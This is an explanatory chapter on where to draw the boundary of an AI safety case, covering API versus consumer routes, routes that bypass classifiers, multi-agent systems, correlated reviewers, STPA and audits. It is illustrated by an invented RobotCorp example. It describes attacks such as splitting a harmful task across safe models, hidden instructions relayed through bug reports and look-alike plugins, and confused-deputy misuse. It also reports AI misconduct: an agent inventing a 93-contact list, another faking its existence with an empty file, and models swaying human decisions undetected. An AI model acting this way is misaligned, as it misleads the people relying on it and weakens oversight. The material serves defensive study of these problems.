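Outside researchers often test a model through its API, since a program can send thousands of questions that way. The results may not hold for the consumer product. This was the central issue in a dispute about election information in autumn 2026.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, founded by Gardner, commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions that voters ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

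*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reports Anthropic's response to a nonprofit's test of Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results through the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. Its consumer product has a banner that sends users to a nonpartisan voter guide, and Anthropic says Claude can find recent information when web search is on but otherwise relies on training data with a cutoff date. A model without search can therefore get registration deadlines wrong. The same problem came up in 2024, when about 50 experts tested five models on election questions through the developer interfaces. In the Las Vegas Sun, they warned that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots'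 websites, but they defended using them because other companies build their own services on them.

Both groups may therefore have run useful tests. The API results are relevant to a voter who uses another company's app, and the web results are relevant to a voter who uses Claude directly. Applying either set of results to the other route requires a comparison. The nonprofit's reply offers one, so it is the right kind of evidence, but its strength depends on what "comparable" means. With 300 questions on each route and an error rate of about one in three, the 90% interval for the difference in error rates would extend about 6 percentage points either way. That would be precise enough to show that the missing safeguards do not account for most of Claude's errors, but not to rule out a smaller effect.

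Anthropic could settle the matter more easily than its critics, because it knows which safeguards were inactive and can run the same questions with them on and off. For the same reason, the developer should bear the burden of proof in a safety case. If it claims that the consumer product is accurate, it needs results from that product, using the account type and settings that ordinary users have. A critic who finds errors through the API has refuted any accuracy claim that covers the API, and has given the developer a reason to check the other routes.

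### Find the routes that nobody listed

It is safer for a developer to start with the computers that run the weights than to list routes from memory, because every request has to arrive at those computers. A team working from memory will list only its products. The team can group a day's requests by the account and settings they came with, then compare the total with the number that passed through the classifiers. The difference is the number of requests that bypassed the classifiers. Some will have done so deliberately, such as those from exempt customers, and somebody should be able to give the reason for every group.

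The team should also test each route by sending a harmless prompt that the classifiers ought to block, then checking for both the refusal and the log entry. Checking for alerts alone would not have revealed the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms, because the same setting had removed the alerts. Still, a route that carries 133 million exchanges without a single alert is worth investigating. The later review flagged roughly one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges, though it used a different classifier, so the rates are only loosely comparable.

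RobotCorp can't count requests at Google's computers, and its main worry is dangerous code, which Google's filters would not catch. It relies instead on its own permissions, tests and reviews. Its inventory should therefore include every way that Gemini's code could get into a robot without passing through them. An engineer might paste code from a chat window, a script might call the API with its own key, or a contractor might use a different agent on a private laptop. RobotCorp may also have a procedure for urgent fixes that postpones review.

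Take the earlier invented figures of 6,000 changes, six dangerous defects, reviewers who catch 99 in 100, and physical limits that stop nine in ten of the rest. If 1% of the changes skip review, and these are no worse than the others, the expected number of harmful defects is

6 × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1) × 0.1 ≈ 0.012,

or about twice the original 0.006. Ordinary mistakes do not look for the open route as an attacker would. But urgent fixes are likely to contain more mistakes than routine work, so the true figure could be higher.

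RobotCorp's routes all pass through the release process. If that process rejects every change that lacks a completed review, including urgent changes, the team can tolerate an incomplete list of routes, because code from an unlisted route would still have to pass the same check.

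## Draw the boundary around several models, agents and outside services

RobotCorp can make every change pass through one release check, but by then several models, agents and outside services may have contributed to it. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) use the term "compound AI system" for a system that combines several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, document search or external tools. Each component may come with its own test results, but combining these results is not enough to make a safety case for the whole system if the components create new hazards when they interact, which they often do.

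### What people build

The most common addition to a model is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. Zaharia and colleagues, citing staff at the software company Databricks, reported in 2024 that about 60% of language-model applications used retrieval. Coding products now often have an orchestrating agent, which divides a job among sub-agents and collects their results. A second model may review the work. Some tools run on other companies' servers, and plugins add tools and instructions that somebody else wrote.

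Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies about their agents in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Few organisations had deliberately connected their agents to each other outside coding. The agents could still affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code, so a company may have a compound system without deciding to build one.

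*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts participants as separate if their outputs can affect one another through messages, shared records, joint decisions or delegated actions. By this definition, two agents that run on the same model are two participants, and one agent that calls several models internally is one participant. Counting models is therefore a poor way to find the boundary of a multi-agent system.

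### Safe parts can make an unsafe whole

An attacker can use a model that refuses harmful requests for a harmful task by giving it only the harmless parts. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that rarely refuses. In their test on deliberately insecure code, one pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. The capable model never produced anything harmful, so testing its refusals would have found nothing wrong. The success rate depended on the pair, and another weak model reached only 4% with the same capable model. The models are also old now, and GPT-4 judged the results. But combinations with the most capable model usually worked best, which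 suggests that the problem grows as models improve.

Even without an attacker, an orchestrator can split a job badly. For example, it may have a sub-agent write motor code without giving it the speed limit. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass work on using a form with required fields. A sub-agent can then stop and ask if the speed-limit field is empty, but the form does not help if the limit entered is wrong.

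Agents can also combine their permissions to do something that none of them could do alone. Suppose one of RobotCorp's sub-agents can edit the speed limit but not the tests, and another can edit the tests but not the limit. Neither can get an excessive speed past the tests alone, but together they can raise the limit and delete the test that would have caught it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden result requires two abilities at once and different agents hold them. A diagram that traces each permission separately will not show this. The proof rules out any general guarantee that safe components make a safe system, but it does not show that a particular combination is dangerous. RobotCorp can remove the danger in this example by preventing all agents from editing the speed tests.

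An agent may not need a permission itself if it can ask another agent that has the permission to act for it. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy. Language models are prone to becoming confused deputies because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority again at every privileged action and giving each sub-agent only the permissions its task requires.

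Untrusted content can reach an agent in the same way. For example, a sub-agent without edit permission might read a customer's bug report that contains a hidden instruction and include the instruction in its summary. The coding agent, which can edit the product, trusts that summary. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes the more general problem of separately checked components interacting unsafely as the software around the model changes.

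According to *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, are vulnerable to this general kind of attack. Each handoff can remove the evidence that would have exposed a false statement, so the paper recommends passing on the original material along with an agent's output. Reid and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, a layer that paraphrases messages to break up hidden instructions. RobotCorp could do both by giving the paraphrase to the coding agent and the original to a checker that has no permission to act.

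False information can also spread without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while organising an event with three other agents. Claude Sonnet could not find the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and the group searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents ran on models from different companies, but this was not enough to stop the error from spreading.

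*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* concludes that a system's safety largely tracks that of its least safe agent. This is a good reason not to average the agents' scores, but it would be a bad rule for a safety case. Jones and colleagues' pair of models was far more dangerous than either model alone, and an independent reviewer can make a system safer than its weakest agent.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe alone and unsafe together, and it treats a group of agents as one bigger agent. A safety case should therefore draw one boundary around all the agents that can affect each other and make its claim about the group. The group is much harder to check than a single agent, because three agents that can each be in 1,000 states have a billion possible combinations of states.

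### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

RobotCorp might add a reviewing model that checks each change before a person sees it. Suppose that the agent introduces a defect in 1% of changes and that the reviewing model misses 5% of defects. If these failures are independent, the share of changes with a defect that gets past the model is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.

Now suppose that the agent and the reviewer run on the same model, and that the reviewer misses 60% of the agent's defects. The share becomes

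0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, or 60 in 10,000.

Across 6,000 changes, the reviewer would miss 36 defects instead of 3. The same reviewer can have both miss rates. The 5% might come from a test using defects that human engineers planted, while many of the agent's own defects come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares.

Running the same reviewer twice would barely help. If the reviewer misses every defect caused by a misunderstanding it shares with the agent, and 5% of the others, an overall miss rate of 60% means that shared misunderstandings cause about 58% of the agent's defects (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60). A second pass would miss all of those again, so undetected defects would fall only from 60 to about 58 in 10,000. Adding a reviewer that independently misses 5% of all defects would lower the figure to 3 in 10,000.

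These numbers are invented, but real reviewers can do as badly. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models update old Python code and then review their own changes for silent differences in behaviour. The models caught about 68% of these errors overall, but one caught none of its own and another caught all of them. Some models correctly explained the Python version difference that had broken their code, then concluded that the code behaved as before.

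Having a model review its own work in a new session may help a little. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 open models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from elsewhere. In a new session, a model's earlier work looks like somebody else's. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found only a small improvement from new sessions, and it was not statistically significant.

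Song also tested whether using a different model for the second review catches more errors. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Some of the records for the Claude reviews were also incomplete. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so RobotCorp should not assume a 5% miss rate without testing it.

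A model from another company can still share the agent's mistakes. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guesses among three wrong options would match about a third of the time. This is a reason to doubt that reviewers are independent, though it is a different quantity from the reviewer's 60% miss rate. Two models can also make the same mistake because they read the same faulty document, and changing one of the models would not fix that.

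*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection of code. It accepts that models from the same family may miss the kinds of flaw they tend to produce, and recommends that several independent agents, possibly running on different models, agree before a change goes ahead. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes on different changes. A reviewer that edits the code can also add defects, so *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) measures whether the final program is more correct and counts the reviewer's fixes and new errors separately.

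RobotCorp needs few examples to tell which calculation is closer to the truth. Suppose it gives the reviewing model ten of the agent's own defects. A reviewer that misses 5% of defects would miss three or more of the ten only about 1% of the time, while one that misses 60% would do so about 99% of the time. At one defect per 100 changes, ten defects take about 1,000 changes to collect. They have to come from bench tests or careful human review, which will also miss some defects, so the measured miss rate may still be too low.

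### List the components

The team should first list every component with its owner, version and permissions, and then decide which components are inside the boundary. The entries below are invented.

| Component | Owner | Version | Permissions | Place in the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and sub-agents | RobotCorp | Fixed scaffold release | Edit code; propose changes | Inside |
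| Gemini | Google | Named model version | Requests actions through the scaffold | Outside; assume Google keeps serving the named version |
| Reviewing model | Another developer | Named model version | Reads changes; can reject them | Model outside, with a tested miss rate; review procedure inside |
| Search index of coding rules | RobotCorp | Date of last update | Adds passages to prompts | Inside |
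| Motor-data service | Motor supplier | None published | Returns each motor's top speed | Outside; assume speeds are correct to within 5% |
| Bug-report plugin | Outside software firm | Fixed copy | Reads customers' reports | Plugin inside; reports outside, assumed hostile |

A component belongs inside the boundary if RobotCorp controls it and the argument relies on how it works. Otherwise it belongs outside, with a written assumption that RobotCorp can check. If RobotCorp can't check the assumption, it should either stop using the component or show that the robots stay safe when the assumption is false. For example, an error in the motor supplier's stated top speed matters much less if a bench test measures the top speed of every motor before its robot ships.

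*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping such assumptions as versioned documents that change with the component. The inventory should also record what components share, such as a model, prompt or data source. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls for similar records across the whole industry, because shared tools and processes make many systems more likely to fail together.

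### Test the connections

Before running any tests, the team can list all the agents' permissions as if one agent held them and look for hazards that agent could cause. This would reveal the pair of sub-agents that can change both the speed limit and its test. The six components in the table form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, few enough for someone to check them all. Checking only the pairs could miss a hazard that needs three components.

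Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the system with and without a connection to find out whether the connection causes a problem. Suppose the coding agent makes a forbidden change in 15% of test jobs when it gets its bug reports from a sub-agent, and in 2% when it does not. The connection then makes an existing weakness worse. If the rate were 2% either way, the connection would not be the cause, and if it were zero only without the connection, the combination would have created the problem. When the sub-agent is disconnected, a person should still give the coding agent a summary of each bug report, because an agent without any report may do nothing and look safe. The comparison can also show that a connection reduces risk. It doesn't work for hazards such as collusion, which only make sense with more than one agent.

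Reid and colleagues also suggest deliberately introducing faults where components meet, such as a corrupted result, a late reply or conflicting results from two tools. The team then records whether the system stops the fault from spreading, makes it worse or recovers from it. RobotCorp could have the motor-data service return a speed in the wrong units and see whether anything stops the code before it reaches a robot.

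### Plan for services that change without notice

Reid and colleagues describe a popular tool that, after a seemingly routine update, still returns the data agents expect, but with instructions hidden in it. An agent that summarises this data can pass the instructions on to other companies' agents within hours. Agents that install their own plugins are at even greater risk. Bai and colleagues' tests of scaffolds include malicious plugins with names that imitate those of trusted plugins.

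A publisher can digitally sign each release of a plugin so that users can check that it came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it. The signature does not show that the plugin is safe. It also does not cover the answers from a remote service, so RobotCorp has to retest those answers regularly.

RobotCorp can retest such a service by asking it questions to which RobotCorp already knows the answers. Suppose an update makes the speeds it gives for 5% of motors wrong. If RobotCorp checks 20 motors chosen at random, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95^20). Checking the same 20 motors the next day adds nothing if the same speeds are still wrong, but checking a new random 20 each day raises the chance to about 95% after three days. If the supplier allows it, a better solution is to keep a tested copy of the data on RobotCorp's own computers and update it on a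 schedule. The data is then inside the boundary and can't change without RobotCorp's knowledge.

The team also has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. The safest default is for the agent to stop any work that needs the service. If RobotCorp wants the agent to continue with a substitute, it has to test the substitute beforehand as part of the system.

### When agents meet other parties' agents

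So far RobotCorp has been able to draw the boundary itself, because it chose and connected the components. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from two harder situations. In one, several organisations' agents interact under shared rules, as in an online marketplace. In the other, agents meet on the open internet, where no common rules bind them. A company can move into either of these situations without noticing. If a customer's agent starts writing the bug reports, RobotCorp's agent is dealing with one that RobotCorp has never tested.

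Hammond and colleagues argue that part of the work has to happen above the level of individual companies. They criticise the current practice of testing AI systems in isolation. Developers may need to test their agents together but hesitate to share commercial secrets, so governments could help them coordinate. Hammond and colleagues also want identifiers for agents, secure communication protocols and ways to undo an agent's actions. They expect companies to build some of these for profit, but to build too few tools for reporting incidents.

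The best argument for moving assurance to the marketplace is that it can catch harms no participant can see. Pricing agents may learn that competitors match any price cut, and so keep prices high without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models. Each agent may look harmless within its owner's boundary, and the owner profits from the high prices, but the marketplace operator can compare everyone's prices and pause trading.

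A marketplace's operator usually can't inspect the participants' agents. A protocol can check that a message has a "deadline" field, but that doesn't ensure that both companies mean the same thing by it. The operator also may not know how many independent participants the marketplace has. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

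Later proposals mostly divide the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to set rules for how agents delegate and share context, and deployers to test how their agents behave together. It treats testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure as a joint responsibility. Reid and colleagues would have marketplaces enforce message formats, provide a shared test environment and monitor the whole population of agents. Each company would still govern its own agents. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to do the marketplace's part. A company there should treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker, and either restrict its own agent severely or rely on voluntary standards that are still immature.

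Dividing responsibility for safety cases between the marketplace and the companies whose agents use it is more convincing than leaving all of it to the marketplace. The marketplace should make a safety case for market-wide hazards, such as prices that rise together, because only it can observe and stop them. Each company still needs its own case for what its agent may do, and should assume the worst about other parties' agents except where the marketplace enforces a limit. The law does not yet settle who is liable if both cases fail, and Hammond and colleagues point out that liability is often unclear even when a single agent causes harm.

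Suppose RobotCorp uses an agent to buy motors from suppliers' agents. It cannot test those agents, but it can limit its own to 20 orders a day of at most $5,000 each. The agent can then spend at most $9 million over 90 days, however badly the other agents behave, which is below RobotCorp's $10 million threshold. The payment system must enforce the cap, because the agent itself could be persuaded to ignore it. The cap limits only spending on orders, so RobotCorp still has to test the motors before they go into robots.

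## Decide how much of the organisation and its users to include

In the earlier invented example, RobotCorp's reviewers and the robots' physical limits reduced six dangerous defects to an expected 0.006 harmful ones. Suppose that a manager who likes the agent doubles its output without hiring anyone, and that the hurried reviewers now catch only 95 defects in 100 instead of 99. If the physical limits still stop nine in ten of the rest, the expected number of harmful defects becomes

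12 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.06,

or ten times the original figure, although the model, scaffold and tools are the same. A safety case that covers only software cannot account for this increase. A sociotechnical boundary can, because it also takes in people and the rules, incentives, training and habits that affect what they do with a model's output.

Machine learning researchers took up the idea partly through work on fairness. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes a "framing trap", in which people want a property such as fairness to hold for a whole system but model only part of it. For example, a program may score defendants' risk of reoffending fairly, but the judge who decides whom to detain may follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others. Testing the scores therefore cannot show that the court's decisions are fair.

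*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation: what the AI system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects institutions and society. At RobotCorp, the first layer would include the agent's defect rate, and the second would include whether reviewers notice the defects. The third might include whether engineers who no longer write much code gradually lose the skill to review it.

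### Severe losses with nobody hiding anything

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses two incidents to dispute Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In both cases, a faulty change reached live systems through a privileged route, ordinary controls failed to stop it, and no covert behaviour was needed.

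CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers took as the threshold for severe harm. But Knight is highly relevant to RobotCorp, whose limit is $10 million, since Knight lost about that much every minute. The two incidents show that whoever writes a safety case can't simply assume that ordinary oversight works. They are too few to show how often controls fail, and the reviewers don't attribute either to an AI agent.

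The reviewers also objected that Google DeepMind had not described the oversight its argument relied on. The paper did not specify who reviews the AI's work, who can approve it, how fast someone can intervene, or how to shut the AI down. People may also oversee AI less well than they oversee employees, because an AI can produce more work than anyone can read, many copies with the same weights may fail in the same way, and companies can save money by loosening checks. People also tend to trust automated output too readily and to stop reacting to frequent alarms. In Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers note that persuasion or time pressure might explain this better than stealth, but either would be a problem for oversight.

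RobotCorp's team took the same assumption from Google DeepMind's case. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the assumption because no measurement could show it to be false. They replaced it with a testable claim that RobotCorp's checks catch at least a stated share of planted harmful changes, with few enough false alarms for developers to tolerate. The test assumes an adversary who codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer.

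### Map who controls what

An author can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, to describe oversight in enough detail to check it. Mylius (2025) works through its four stages in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. A team defines the losses, hazards and boundary, maps the control structure, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out why they might happen. RobotCorp can start from its existing hazard, a robot exceeding its speed limit for shared workspaces.

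A controller is a person, team, program or organisation that makes decisions about something else. Its commands and restrictions are called control actions, and it receives feedback on their effects. It also has a representation of what it controls, which may be wrong or out of date. As *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains, one controller can control another, so a control structure usually has several levels. The table shows a partly invented control structure for RobotCorp, from the top level down.

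| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product development | The project and its budget | Sets deadlines; funds safety work | Weekly count of finished changes |
| Safety team | The agent and the release process | Sets permissions; suspends the agent; withdraws its code | Monitoring alerts; incident reports |
| Engineer | The agent's jobs | Assigns, corrects and stops jobs | The agent's code and explanations |
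| Code reviewers | What enters the product | Approve or reject changes | The code and test results |
| Coding agent | Draft code | Edits files; proposes changes | Test results and error messages |
| Customer's operator | The robot | Starts and stops it | Its movements and warnings |

The head of product development sees how many changes the agent finishes but not how rushed the reviewers are, so doubling the output looks like a success.

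In the third stage, the team considers four ways in which each control action could lead to the hazard: the controller may not take it, may take it when it is harmful, may take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or may continue it for too long or stop too soon. For the safety team's power to suspend the agent, these might be:

- The team does not suspend an agent that has begun to write dangerous speeds.
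- The team suspends the agent halfway through a repair to a speed limiter, and the unfinished repair stays in the product.
- The team suspends the agent only after its code has reached robots in service.
- The team lifts the suspension before anyone has found the cause.

A full description of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the action, what is wrong with it, the circumstances in which it occurs and the hazard it could lead to. A reviewer can then trace, for example, a concern about an office procedure to a hazard involving a robot arm.

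The fourth stage is to look for causes, some of which can arise even when everybody follows the procedure. The safety team might suspend the agent too late because an alert sat in a queue all weekend, or because two managers had to approve the suspension. The team might wrongly believe that every robot has a speed limiter. The head of product development might have promised a delivery for Friday and pressured the team to wait.

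Each cause suggests a requirement, such as letting whoever is on call suspend the agent without approval. Barrett and colleagues deal with most of the delay by requiring every change to pass its checks before it enters the product. If RobotCorp detects scheming after a change has entered the product, it takes the agent's contributions since the last verified version out of every build until someone has rechecked them. Suspending the agent doesn't change the code in robots that customers already have, so RobotCorp has to audit that code, recall robots if necessary, and rely on the robots' physical limits in the meantime.

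### Two trials on AI companies

Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues, in which an AI company lets an untrusted agent do research with valuable code. Mylius drew the boundary around the whole company, including its monitors, auditors and developers, and left the internet outside. Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards and analysed one of them, an agent sending sensitive data to outsiders.

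One technical cause was that a command to reset the agent's memory might fail without anyone checking that it had worked. An organisational cause was that the responsible team might detect an attempt to send data out but keep the agent running, because the research was urgent and security staff lacked the authority to insist on stopping it. Testing the model would not reveal that lack of authority.

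The trial shows that STPA can add causes to an existing safety case, but Mylius acknowledges that another method might also have found them, and the original sketch was not meant to be complete. The trial also didn't use a real company's records. The best evidence that STPA takes little effort comes from a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found several defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that is a judgement in hindsight.

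*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that is closer to RobotCorp's situation. It concerns a coding agent inside a generic AI company, with a safety and security team above the engineers and the engineers above the agent. Carlucci and colleagues built this structure from public documents and combined STPA with two related methods.

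They used one of these methods to check whether published safety frameworks and regulations describe complete control loops. They found a named controller who could temporarily expand deployment before an audit but none who could reduce it. Four control actions had no named owner, including the power to pause or restrict the AI and the duty to report incidents. Companies may well have people in these roles, but outsiders can't tell from the documents.

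The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues describe how several controls might weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the agent writes more code. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster. If four independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes, 1 in 10,000 gets past all four. If each check comes to miss 20%, 16 in 10,000 get through.

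Changing the model's weights can suddenly create a similar gap, because the company calibrated its monitoring for the old model. The agent's own code can also weaken the checks. As the agent writes more of the product and its tests, reviewers increasingly judge its new work against its old work, including any systematic mistakes in it.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so these patterns are plausible but were not observed. Their public sources also describe how people are supposed to work, whereas the method is designed for observing what people actually do. RobotCorp could investigate the drift with its own records, for example by plotting changes per reviewer and open permission exceptions each month.

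### The whole system, including those who bear the risk

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues against approving a high-risk AI system on product tests alone, and gives four ways such a case can fail. The developer may update the model after the tests without proper change control. The test software may be faulty, or a model deployed inside the company may tamper with it. Managers may weaken oversight under commercial pressure if nobody has the authority to refuse. Staff may lack the necessary skills or not feel able to report mistakes.

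The reviewers consider any one of these enough to undermine confidence in the deployment. That seems too strong for small lapses, since an overdue training course would not invalidate every test. But the basic argument is sound, because a test shows how one version behaved on a certain day, and the company's practices determine whether people will still be using that version under the same controls a month later.

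*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) proposes a structure for the whole case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against values such as fairness and human autonomy. An integrated argument connects technical claims to social and organisational ones. A grounded argument uses established safety practice, such as deriving requirements from hazards.

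The structure links arguments at three levels. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the AI and who bears its risks. At RobotCorp, the company and its customers gain cheaper software, while people who work beside the robots bear most of the physical danger. The argument would have to justify that distribution, and Habli and colleagues would not accept an arrangement that leaves some people with only risk. The next level is a safety argument for each system, covering the system's whole working life both inside and outside its intended conditions.

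The lowest level concerns the models. For a general-purpose model such as Gemini, Habli and colleagues ask for claims about particular capabilities and the guardrails against them, supported by evaluations, independent audits and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. If RobotCorp adapts Gemini to its own work, for example by adding a searchable index of its coding rules, it can justify the addition in a separate argument about that purpose.

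They also want authors to separate a model's technical abilities from assumptions about people and society. The claim that a model could help a non-expert cause harm with a biological weapon depends on the assumptions that the person has hostile intentions and access to materials. An author who writes only about the model may not examine those assumptions or the defences they suggest.

The system argument has to reflect how people really work. In intensive care, official procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before they give a drug through a drip, but in an emergency they may start the drug on a doctor's spoken instruction. An AI system that required an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. RobotCorp's staff may also depart from procedure, for example by postponing the review of an urgent fix, and a safety case based on the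 written procedures would leave out such departures.

The BIG argument is still a template, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements. RobotCorp could adopt its links between the model, system and ethical arguments without waiting for those methods, because a statement of who benefits and who is at risk would help whoever approves the agent.

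### What a wide boundary costs

Evidence about organisations is hard to get. Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank their hazards because they had no data on how often the problems occur or how bad the consequences are. RobotCorp has its own records, but these will not resolve every doubt. Barrett and colleagues raise the possibility that continued use of the agent will change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. They rate this doubt as serious and write that more evidence cannot resolve it. Drawing a control structure also takes judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different ones from the same sources. A reviewer may therefore be unable to tell a careless omission from a reasonable simplification.

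A wide boundary can also make it unclear who is responsible for what. An engineer might leave the speed limit for the reviewer to check, while the reviewer assumes that an automatic test covers it. RobotCorp could make poor code look acceptable by counting on its customers' operators to press the emergency stop in time. Naming one controller for each action helps only if that controller has the power to act, which the security staff in Mylius's scenario lacked.

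Staff and policies also change faster than most machinery. Suppose that RobotCorp has ten reviewers, each with a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one leaves during the safety case's three months is

1 − 0.8^(10/4) ≈ 0.43.

If the argument depended on those ten people, it would have a nearly 50% chance of needing revision before it expired. A new bonus scheme could also change how all ten work, even if nobody left.

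These are good reasons not to include every influence on every employee, but they do not justify leaving out the reviewers. Without reviewers, the expected number of harmful defects in the original example would be 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 instead of 0.006. An author can claim the lower figure only by including the reviewers and showing that they catch what the case says they catch. Otherwise, the author has to accept the higher figure.

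RobotCorp should therefore include a working practice if its argument relies on it, and describe the role instead of the person who fills it. The description "two trained reviewers, neither of whom assigned the job" stays true when someone leaves, if replacements pass the same test on planted defects. Where possible, RobotCorp should also use mechanisms instead of assumptions about how managers will behave. If the release process limits each reviewer to a fixed number of changes a day, nobody can double the agent's output without hiring more reviewers or openly changing the limit.

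Barrett and colleagues leave RobotCorp's corporate functions and the decision-maker outside the boundary. This is reasonable for most corporate functions but less convincing for the decision-maker, who in their scenario is the head of product development and whose deadlines and budgets can weaken the checks. RobotCorp should include that person's decisions that affect review capacity or the power to suspend the agent, but can leave the rest of their work outside.

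### Separate process assurance and embedded assessors

Evidence about how a company works, such as how it controls changes, trains reviewers and investigates incidents, is called process assurance and can go in a separate file. RobotCorp could maintain one process file for all its products and cite it in each safety case. A new training policy would then require revising one file instead of every safety case. But the cited evidence has to support the exact claim. For example, an auditor's finding that RobotCorp has a review procedure is no evidence that its reviewers catch 99 defects in 100.

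A company can check its own processes through internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Ferentinos and colleagues, 2025) considers this option. Internal auditors have easy access, but they work for the company they audit. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes work on third-party compliance reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify developers' claims and assess their systems and practices. Its four assurance levels range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that can withstand deception.

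Continuous checking is better suited to gradual drift than an annual visit. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, changes per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of permission exceptions. Because some of these measures could help an attacker, they recommend publishing only summaries and giving the full figures to an auditor in confidence.

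In *send them in*, Leicht goes further and proposes permanently placing a few people from an outside organisation in each AI lab, where they would read its internal chat, examine logs and talk to executives. Leicht argues that many serious risks arise from institutional decisions, such as how to set up a training run. These decisions can come long before deployment and are hard to assign to a particular model or product. Embedded assessors could notice pressure on a safety team that never appears in a document. But they might come to share the company's assumptions after a year among its staff, so they should rotate and report to somebody outside. They would also need a clear way to raise an alarm, because they could see a bad decision without having the power to stop it.

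Permanent assessors would be excessive for a robot maker with one coding agent. RobotCorp could instead ask someone outside product development to spend a few days each quarter with the reviewers, compare their work with the written procedure, and recheck a sample of approved changes. An outside assessor at Google would help RobotCorp more, because RobotCorp can observe its own reviewers but not how Google tests and changes Gemini.

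## State what the model and its deployment assume and guarantee of each other

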